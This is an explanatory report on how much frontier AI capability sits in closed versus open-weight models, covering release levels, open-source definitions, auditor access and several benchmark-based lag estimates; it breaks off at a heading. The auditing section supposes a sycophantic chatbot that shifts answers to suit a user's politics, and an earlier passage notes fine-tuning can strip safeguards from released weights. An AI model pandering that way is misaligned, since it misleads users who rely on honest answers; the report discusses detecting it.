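# How much frontier AI capability sits in closed systems, and what openness does for oversight

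## What open, closed and auditable mean

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model does its task well (for a language model, predicting the next piece of text). The finished weights hold whatever the model has learned. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion of them. Meta used about 1.7 million hours of graphics-chip time to train it, according to a database of AI models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Copying the finished file takes almost no computing time by comparison.

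Anyone who has a model's weights file can run the model, study it and change it. People usually change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in safeguards, and that a developer who has published weights cannot take them back.

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so others can use it only through the developer's interface, if at all. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The most capable models are mostly closed, which raises the questions of how much of the highest capability sits in closed systems and whether those systems are harder for outsiders to oversee. People often answer both questions with the word "open", but it covers too many different things to answer either.

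### From internal use to full release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of model release, from fully closed to fully open. With later practice and licence terms added, the gradient looks roughly like this.

At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher, and Google its image generator Imagen, while only their own staff could use them. Solaiman warns that a developer who does this can cherry-pick the examples it shows.

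The next level of access is restricted release, in which the developer gives the model, or its strongest abilities, only to selected organisations. The developer can refuse risky uses and withdraw access later, but it also decides who can examine the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that selected customers may receive versions with fewer guardrails. Someone who tests only the public product learns little about those versions.

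At the next level of access, the public can use the model but doesn't get its weights. The developer may offer only a website or app, as Midjourney did when it let people generate images through the chat service Discord. Or it may offer an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send inputs to the developer's servers and get outputs back, as OpenAI did when it first released GPT-3. The developer can log requests, limit their number and block users. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights.

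At the next level of openness, the weights can be downloaded under a licence. A restrictive licence forbids certain uses, or all commercial use, while a permissive one such as MIT or Apache sets few conditions. The difference matters a good deal to companies that take care to comply with licences, but less to users who intend to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use, and they consider such terms hard to enforce.

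The developers of the most open models publish the weights, training code and data. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, did this with its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models and the Pile, the dataset used to train them.

A model can move along these steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, studying the risks as it went. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first offered a hosted version. A developer can easily make a model more open, but it can't reliably withdraw the weights once others have downloaded them.

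For counting models, Epoch AI uses six accessibility labels, which make a good working classification.

| Step | What an outsider can do | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing | Unreleased |
| Restricted release | Use the model, if selected | Unreleased, since the public has no access |
| Public website or app | Type inputs and read outputs | Hosted access (no API) |
| Public API | The same, from their own software and at scale | API access |
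| Downloadable weights, restrictive licence | Run, study and modify the model, within the terms | Open weights (restricted use) or Open weights (non-commercial) |
| Downloadable weights, permissive licence | Run, study and modify the model freely | Open weights (unrestricted) |
| Weights with code and data | Also examine and repeat the training | No label of its own |

Epoch AI's accessibility labels don't fit these categories exactly. Epoch defines "unreleased" as having no public access, so a model that fifty companies use under contract would presumably get the same label as one that only its developer uses. For open models, the database records the availability of training code in a separate field. According to its documentation, only 2,881 of its 3,731 models have an accessibility label.

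The labels "open" and "closed" work for single releases but badly for brand names, which can cover both kinds of model. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, therefore codes a model family as "mixed" when its developer offers some members for download and withholds others. It does not automatically count a mention of such a family as open-weight when no specific model is named.

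Someone who can download a large model may still be unable to use it, because it will not run on an ordinary computer. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release (whether a component is available) from access (whether people have the machines, tools and skill to use it). A university group may get more use out of a closed model's cheap API than out of a downloadable model it lacks the hardware to run.

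### Why most "open" models are only open-weight

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, called the definition, which took two years to develop, a starting point (BigDATAwire, 2024).

The definition takes over four freedoms from software. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer has to publish three things:

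- the weights and other parameters
- the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

A developer who releases weights alone and calls them "open source weights" must meet the same three conditions.

Most releases called "open" include only the first item. Özcan and colleagues observe that many leave out the training data or the full code, sometimes for defensible reasons such as privacy or commercial advantage. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that people call models "open-source" whether everything is published or some parts are withheld.

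When volunteers tested the definition on real models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. The organisation says these were trial results, not certifications. The volunteers thought BLOOM, a language model that Solaiman placed at the fully open end of her gradient, would probably pass only if its legal terms changed. So a developer can publish every component of a model and still not meet the definition of "open source" because of the licence.

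Some critics think the definition is too weak because it does not require developers to publish all their training data. Schneier (2024) argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is a neural network's source code, because the data is how the model gets programmed. On that view, a definition of open source that lets developers withhold data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily use its original data, and that requiring developers to publish all of it would exclude open-source AI from fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing patient records. Its compromise requires developers to share data that they may lawfully pass on, say where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest in detail. FOSS Force (2025) reported that the critics Amanda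 Brock and Bruce Perens were still unconvinced a year later.

Both camps agree that releasing the weights alone does not make a model open source. Their disagreement matters for oversight because even a model that meets the definition may have been trained on data that an outside investigator knows only from the developer's description.

### What an auditor can reach

Brundage and colleagues describe oversight as a way to check whether AI systems and their developers are as safe and secure as the developers claim, because users and the wider public bear the consequences if they are not. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do this work, along with regulators, private auditors and independent researchers.

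A system's auditability is how far auditors can check its developer's claims, and it depends heavily on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot is sycophantic, shifting its answers to suit the user's politics.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, she can ask the same question twice, once as a self-described conservative and once as a liberal, and compare the answers. She can repeat this with thousands of questions, but she learns only about the ones she thought to ask.

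White-box access means she can inspect and modify the model's weights and internal activity. She can then test whether a simple classifier can predict the user's professed politics from that activity alone. If it cannot, that is better evidence that the chatbot will not pander in this way than any number of matching answers.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results and deployment details. With this access, the auditor might read the records of who rated the chatbot's answers during training and find that the raters were unrepresentative, which Casper and colleagues give as a clue to biases the model may have learned.

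Some kinds of access fall between black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives limited internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. What Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any analysis on the weights, while the developer's system prevents her from copying them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat them as separate. Under either definition, someone with white-box access may not see the training data.

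### Closed does not mean un-auditable

"Closed" describes who holds a system's weights, and "auditable" describes what an independent person can check. A system can be closed, auditable, both or neither.

| | Auditors can see training data and internal records | Auditors cannot see them |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | A closed model that the developer opens to inspectors, under confidentiality | A closed model that outsiders know only through its public interface, or not at all |
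| Downloadable weights | A model published with its code and data | An open-weight model with secret training data |

Systems in the top left cell need some arrangement to keep the weights and trade secrets from leaking. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds. A developer can run auditors' analyses on its own servers through a research API, or bring auditors into a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws can also bind auditors to secrecy and independence, as they already do in finance. An auditor under such terms could learn more about a closed model than the public can learn about many open-weight ones.

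The bottom right cell is the opposite case, where anyone with the hardware can examine the weights but nobody outside the company can say for certain what went into them. An investigator also can't learn from the weights how the company secures its information, uses models internally or makes safety decisions, all of which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

The best reason for treating openness and oversight as connected is that people who download a model's weights can inspect them without anyone's permission, whereas inspectors of a closed model need the developer's consent or a law that compels it. Without such a law, the developer can choose the inspectors and set the terms. People who have downloaded weights can keep examining them even after the developer no longer wants the model examined.

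### Five things that "concentration" can mean

Claims that capability is concentrated in closed systems also run several measurements together. At least five are in use:

- time lag: how many months earlier the closed frontier stood where the best open-weight model stands now
- score gap: the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date
- share of frontier models: what fraction of the models at or near the frontier are closed
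- share of usage or spending: how much of the world's AI use, or of the money people pay for it, goes to closed models or to a few firms
- share of computing power: who owns the chips and data centres that train and run the models

Time lag and score gap are easy to confuse because they describe the same distance in different units. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the distance both in months and in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks. If the closed frontier rises at a steady r points a month and open-weight models trail by L months, the score gap is r × L. With a lag of six months and progress of one point a month, the gap is six points. If progress doubles in speed, the gap becomes twelve points while the lag stays at six months, so reports of a widening gap and a stable lag can both be true.

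The share of frontier models that are closed depends on how the frontier is defined. In the strict sense, it is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date, so only one model, or a few tied models, can qualify. Researchers who want to count frontier models need a wider definition. Epoch AI's database marks a model as frontier if it ranked among the top five by training computation when it was released. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. An open-weight model that was trained with relatively little computation and matched the best closed model eight months late would be frontier by their definition but not by Epoch AI's.

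Usage and spending can vary independently of openness and capability. An open-weight model may score close to the best and attract few users, or score well below it and attract many because it is cheap. Economists often summarise shares of usage or spending with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. Spending figures miss some usage, since a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays the model's developer nothing. A user who downloads weights from one company may well have to rent another company's computers to run them.

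## How far open models trail on public capability indices

To measure how many months or points the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, researchers need a single score for every model, old and new. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored as the percentage a model gets right, and no single benchmark can provide that score. Nearly all 2026 models score close to 100 per cent on tests from 2023, and tests from 2026 are so hard that 2023 models score close to zero. Capability indices avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks. The most carefully documented estimate of the lag uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

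### How the ECI turns many benchmarks into one score

The ECI borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, outline the version for AI models that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, and that its score on any benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as that capability increases. The standard curve is

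expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks.

On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and an s of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score about 5 per cent, a model at 150 would score 73 per cent, and a model at 158 would score 93 per cent. The step from 150 to 158 would therefore add 20 percentage points. On a test with a difficulty of 110, the same step would add almost nothing, since both models would get nearly everything right.

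Epoch has a large table of model scores on benchmarks, with many gaps because nobody ran that model on that test. It estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that best reproduce all the available scores. The gaps do little harm as long as enough models took both older and newer tests to link the two.

The resulting scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In the table published with Epoch's latest lag estimate, Llama 2 70B scores 113, the first GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-5.5 Pro has the highest score, 159.

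Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index to new data. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the May 2026 table, while OpenAI's o3 went from 144.2 to 147.3. Part of the change may come from how the tables list models, because the older one scored the same model separately at different settings and the newer one gives each model a single score. Subtracting one score from another is safe only within the same edition. In October, Epoch described a gap of 7 points as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but in the May table those two models are less than 3 points apart.

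### Epoch's lag calculation

Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards did the latest analysis for Epoch, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports. It covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that window they:

1. find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by that date
2. look back through the models that held the overall record in the past
3. find the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model
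4. count the days since then

The average over all the days is the lag.

The third step needs a significance test because every ECI score is an estimate. The researchers randomly resample the real benchmark scores, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and then refit the whole index. They repeat this many times to produce slightly different versions of the ECI, which statisticians call bootstrap samples. If the open-weight model scores higher than the past record-holder in at least 5 per cent of the versions, they count it as having plausibly caught up. Comparing the two models within the same version matters because a resample that raises one model's score will often raise the other's too.

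This rule is generous to open models, since one that loses to an older closed model in 94 versions out of 100 still counts as matching it. Epoch therefore also gives a figure based on a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

| Period | What counts as catching up | Average lag | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | As published in October 2025 | 3 months | About 7 points |
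| January to May 2026 | Ahead in at least 5% of bootstrap samples | 4 months | 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) |
| January to May 2026 | Higher main estimate | 6 months | The same 8 points |

Epoch's figures show that the gap has widened slightly. This would be a weak basis for policy, because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one covers five months, in which only two new models took the open-weight lead.

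The score gap offers a check on the lag because it needs no significance test. Epoch AI averages the difference between the two leading scores each day. It puts the frontier's recent pace at 14 to 15 points a year, which fits the rise in its May table from 136.0 for OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, 8 points take 6.4 to 6.9 months, much closer to the strict figure of six months than to the headline figure of four. Four months of progress would add only about 5 points, so the 5 per cent rule in effect leaves about 3 points of the gap uncounted. Six months is therefore the better estimate of the lag, while four months is roughly the shortest lag that the uncertainty in the scores allows.

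Epoch thinks even these figures may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI score is 151.6, which is 6.1 points below the 157.7 of GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model on that day.

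The strict lag starts when the frontier first rose above 151.6. In early November 2025, the highest score was GPT-5 Pro's 150.2. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November and raised the record to 153.45, above Kimi K2.6's score. From 18 November to 20 April is 153 days, or about five months.

Under the generous rule, the lag depends on which closed models count as tied with Kimi K2.6. If only Gemini 3 Pro does, the lag runs from 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the record, and falls to 130 days. If GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) also counts as tied, the lag runs from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models, and falls to 74 days. A difference of 2.6 points, well within the uncertainty of either score, can therefore halve the lag.

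Release day is also when a model's lag is shortest. After that the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Applying the strict rule to Epoch's table gives this pattern:

| Best open-weight model | ECI | Period in the lead | Strict lag at start and end of period | Score gap during period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 1 to 26 January | 260 to 285 days | 7.7 |
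| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 27 January to 19 April | 173 to 255 days | 6.0 to 9.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 20 April to 28 May | 153 to 191 days | 6.1 to 7.8 |

The score gaps average 8.2 points over the whole window, which matches Epoch's result. The lags average about seven months, a month more than Epoch's strict figure. Epoch describes the strict rule in a single sentence, which is too little detail to trace the difference.

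### How many of the top models are open

The same table shows roughly what share of frontier models have open weights. Twenty models score 150 or more, at least as high as GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 is the only one that Epoch labels open-weight. Seventeen are available only through an API, and two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max, have no access label.

The one-in-twenty count may overstate the gap, for two reasons. OpenAI accounts for nine of the twenty models because it released several versions in quick succession, some with a separate "Pro" model. Of the seven developers with models at this level, one has an open-weight model. The table also has no ECI score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong open-weight model released four days after Kimi K2.6.

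Lowering the threshold from 150 to 145 gives 43 models, of which at least 8 (19 per cent) are open-weight. Closed models dominate most at the very top, and a user who can accept a model about a year behind the frontier has a reasonable choice of open-weight models.

All eight of those open-weight models come from Chinese developers, but the gap between open and closed models has a different history from the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The best open-weight model was sometimes American or French during that period, as Meta's Llama models and Mistral's Mixtral each led for a time in 2023 and 2024.

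### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and compares their prices, publishes the Intelligence Index. Version 4.3.2 combines ten evaluations, including Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a copy of the index from 17 June 2026 to calculate the lag for each open-weight model that outscored all earlier open-weight models. Of 324 models, 23 qualified. The lag is the number of months between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of the open-weight model. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at the time and matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the longest was 9.8 months, for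 DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

These figures are lower than Epoch's strict ones partly because they measure the lag only on release days, not between releases. But the two indices also place some models differently. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek-V3 at its release had only just reached the level of Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, which put it nearly ten months behind. On the ECI, it scores 6 points above Claude 3 Opus and was 105 days behind the frontier, which had passed its level with the release of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

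The two indices also show opposite trends. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag has shrunk from almost ten months to between two and three and a half months. On the ECI, the strict lag on release day rose from 33 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 to 105 days for DeepSeek-V3 and 153 days for Kimi K2.6. The likely reasons include the choice of tests. As yaroslavvb notes, the Artificial Analysis index applies today's hard benchmarks to models of every date, so the 2023 models all score low and their order is noisy. The ECI also uses older benchmarks, so it should be more reliable for the early years.

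Older estimates do not settle the matter. In 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year. Citing that report and Epoch's later work, Fogelson and colleagues describe the delay as "often less than a year", which is compatible with either trend.

Score gaps on the Artificial Analysis index are harder still to follow over time, because the company keeps changing the tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on version 4.0 at its release, three points behind the leading closed models, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. In June, on version 4.1, the gap was nine points, with GLM-5.2 at 51 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60. GLM-5.2 is the better of the two open-weight models but has the lower score, which shows how much the change of version matters. The June scores can still be compared with each other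 because they come from a single version, and they show that an open-weight model could be just over three months behind in time and nine points behind in score.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* again showed a gap of nine points, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Moonshot's newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, at 44. Both models came out after Epoch's lag window closed, so this comparison is more current than the ECI estimate. The gap also depends on how much computation the models spend on each task, which users can set. It was nine points at the maximum settings and 16 at the lowest, where GPT-6 Astra scored 46 and Kimi K3 scored 30. GPT-6 Astra at its lowest setting even outscored Kimi K3 at its highest, at a price of $0.82 per task against $2.00.

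### Catch-up times by era

Some analysts think it is a mistake to put all models on one scale. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to the period when people cared about it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each. In the early scaling era, developers mostly made models larger. In the reasoning era, models learned to work through a problem at length before answering. In the agentic era, models carry out long tasks with tools, such as writing and testing software.

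Within each era, the index sets the best result on each benchmark to 100, scores every other model relative to it, and averages each model's scores across the benchmarks. The lag is the time open-weight models took to match the era's first important closed model.

| Era | Closed model to match | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months, if the halving they describe is exact |
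| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The starting gap also shrank, at least between the first two eras. Llama 2 70B began 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the first DeepSeek-R1 began 12.1 points behind in the reasoning era.

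The result rests on just three eras, and the lag halves in the last step only if the count starts from Claude Opus 4.5. If it starts from GPT-5.2, which did better on the researchers' own tests, the lag falls from 8.5 months to 6. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the start of the agentic era. They also say they picked benchmarks partly by personal taste.

The time an open model takes to match a fixed closed model is different from its distance to the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released two successors, and the newer one scored 6 points higher on the ECI. Closed developers also release models more often than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues count an average of 51 days between frontier releases in the agentic era, compared with 213 days in the early scaling era. More frequent releases tend to be smaller steps, which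 makes each one easier to match.

The two methods do at least rank the models in the same order. The ECI also puts Kimi K2.6 above Claude Opus 4.5 and below GPT-5.2.

The indices agree less well about Kimi K3. On the SemiAnalysis composite it may score higher than Claude Fable 5, which would mean that an open-weight model had fully caught up with the closed frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at release, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own published results, it beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues put little weight on their own SemiAnalysis result. They write that SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it and partly because developers can train a model on tasks that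 closely imitate a public benchmark.

They also consider the objection that closed developers now spend longer on safety testing before release, which would make open models look closer than they are. They reply that such delays are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, whereas they estimate 114 days for the model behind Fable 5. This is a fair reply to the claim that delays explain the recent narrowing of the gap, but it doesn't show how far ahead closed developers are when they finish training.

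### Why a gap can close on one scale and widen on another

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap between a rich developer and a poor one must eventually close on some measures, whatever either developer does, but can last forever on others.

They imagine a frontier developer that spends exponentially more on training each year, and a "meek" developer that spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better chips and better algorithms. The effective computing power behind the meek developer's models therefore grows by some factor a each year, and the frontier developer's grows by a larger factor b. If both start from C₀ and P(C) is the performance that computing power C buys, the gap after t years is

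P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

Suppose P has a ceiling, as a test scored from 0 to 100 per cent does. The frontier model approaches the ceiling first, but the meek model keeps improving towards the same ceiling, so the gap shrinks to zero. This holds for any measure that has an upper bound and never falls as computing power increases.

If performance has no ceiling, the outcome depends on how quickly it grows with computing power, C. For measures that grow smoothly enough, the gap closes if they grow more slowly than log log C and persists otherwise. Taking one logarithm turns bᵗC₀ into t log b + log C₀, and the difference between this and the meek developer's t log a + log C₀ still grows every year. After a second logarithm, the difference approaches a constant.

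This matters for the ECI because Ho and colleagues found that the capability scale underneath benchmark scores rises in proportion to log C, which is much faster than log log C. In an invented example of the effect, the frontier model gains 10 capability points a year and the meek model gains 6. Both start at zero and are scored on a benchmark with a difficulty of 20 and the same S-shaped curve as before.

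| Year | Capability: frontier and meek | Capability gap | Benchmark score: frontier and meek | Benchmark gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 and 12 | 8 points | 50% and 17% | 33 points | 0.8 years |
| 5 | 50 and 30 | 20 points | 99.8% and 88% | 12 points | 2 years |
| 8 | 80 and 48 | 32 points | 100% and 99.6% | 0.4 points | 3.2 years |

By year 8 the two models score almost the same on the benchmark, even though the meek model has fallen further behind on the capability scale and in time.

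Which column is more relevant depends on how the model is used. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who write code with AI models. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants it to be right each time. Her success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so in the long run a cheap model serves her about as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that a model can finish with a tolerable error rate. Task length has no ceiling, so he will keep benefiting from the best model.

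Even a single test can support both readings. A rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent correct is less than one percentage point but cuts errors tenfold. The errors matter to someone who needs a model to take thousands of steps without a mistake. By the paper's estimate, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation, so that kind of reliability would continue to require a lot of computation.

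The same effect probably explains some of the cycle that SemiAnalysis describes. At the end of the early scaling era, GPT-4o scored 95.5 on the composite and DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1. Both were close to the ceiling of 100, which left little room for a gap. The gap then reopened on new, harder benchmarks. The ECI avoids most of this problem because its scale has no ceiling and it keeps adding harder tests. That is a good reason to prefer it for measuring distance from the frontier.

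The theorem does not imply that open-weight models will fall behind, however, because their developers are not meek in the paper's sense. According to Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about three times as much training computation as DeepSeek-V3, which came out 16 months earlier. Open-weight developers can also benefit from a rival's spending through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Less than six months after GPT-5 came out, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of it on the ECI, with about an eleventh of the training computation if Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is right. If open-weight developers increased their effective computing power as fast as their closed rivals, the gap on a scale like the ECI would stay constant.

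## How far open models trail on private and independent tests

Developers can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, or on close imitations of them. This is harder with private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret, and with tests that government institutes build and run themselves. The best open-weight models tend to look weaker on these tests. Epoch AI's general index puts them four to six months behind the closed frontier, while estimates from private benchmarks reach ten months.

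### Public against private benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026) compares how far open models trail on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, using about 110 data points. Ihle also runs one of the private benchmarks, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems that they must solve by writing code. Almost all the data came from Epoch's collection of benchmark results.

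The method sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 crossed several of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. If the same two models come first at several thresholds on one benchmark, that pair counts only once.

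A forward-looking chart would plot that gap at September 2024, to show how long open models took to match the best closed models of that month. A backward-looking chart would plot it at January 2025, to show how old the gaps were that the best open model had just closed. Ihle looks backward because nobody yet knows how long open models will take to match current closed models. Of the gaps that opened three months ago, only those that closed within three months have a known length, so a forward-looking chart would make recent gaps look short.

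Readers of the study noticed that looking backward can overstate how far open models trail. Suppose one closed model scores 30 per cent in March, another scores 40 per cent in August, and an open model jumps straight to 40 per cent in December. The method records gaps of nine and four months, although the open model is at most four months behind. This is why the study records a gap of about ten months for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Ihle's figures will therefore tend to be higher than Epoch's release-day lags, regardless of model quality. The comparison between public and private benchmarks is more reliable than either number alone, since the same rule applies to both.

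In late May 2026, open models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The two sets of benchmarks show much the same trend, although they have no tests in common. The growth fits the ECI better than the Artificial Analysis index, on which the lag has shrunk since December 2024. But Ihle's study and the ECI share some data, so they don't confirm each other independently.

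### Why the private gap is longer

Ihle suspects that developers of open models train towards public tests or fail to filter test questions out of their training data. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes only that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to be seen as close behind the best closed models. He thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting alone.

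The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, provides the best check on this. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had committed to beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. On DeepSeek's published results, the model looked about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

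Some of CAISI's scores show where the difference arises. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 questions are "semi-private", meaning a few outside companies may have seen them.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
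| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No score |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software test and by 34 on the private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model that is smaller and cheaper than OpenAI's best, falls behind in the same way (last column). Either both developers trained these models towards public tests, or cheaper models, open or closed, do well on familiar problems and fall behind on unfamiliar ones. Training towards the test probably explains some of the difference between public and private benchmarks, but CAISI's figures don't show that open developers do it more than closed ones.

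Poor hosting is another possible cause of the gap. People who run private benchmarks on Chinese models often rent them from third-party companies that promise not to store the questions, and those companies sometimes set up a model badly, which lowers its scores. But CAISI's evaluation suggests that hosting is unlikely to be the main cause. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out errors, and still found a lag of about eight months.

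Missing data is harder to dismiss. Few benchmarks test every important model, so for each threshold Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would have crossed it first. Ihle overruled the model only to accept data points it had rejected. One reader pointed out that METR, which measures how long a task an AI model can complete, had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025. On Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark, every first crossing of a threshold by an open model relies on scores that Ihle added by hand from public or self-reported sources, which may make the gap on public tests look too short.

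The first model to reach a given score has often been lucky too. Closed models get more chances at a lucky score because benchmark owners usually test more of them, which would lengthen the measured gap. Two known leaks of private test questions can also lengthen it, by raising closed models' scores without helping open ones. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to most of its problems, and ARC Prize sends its semi-private questions to closed developers' own servers whenever it tests their models.

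Most of these errors raise the private figure, so 8 to 10 months is probably a little too long as a general estimate. Ihle still guesses that open models trail by more on real work than on any benchmark, because the large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

### CAISI's estimates across several domains

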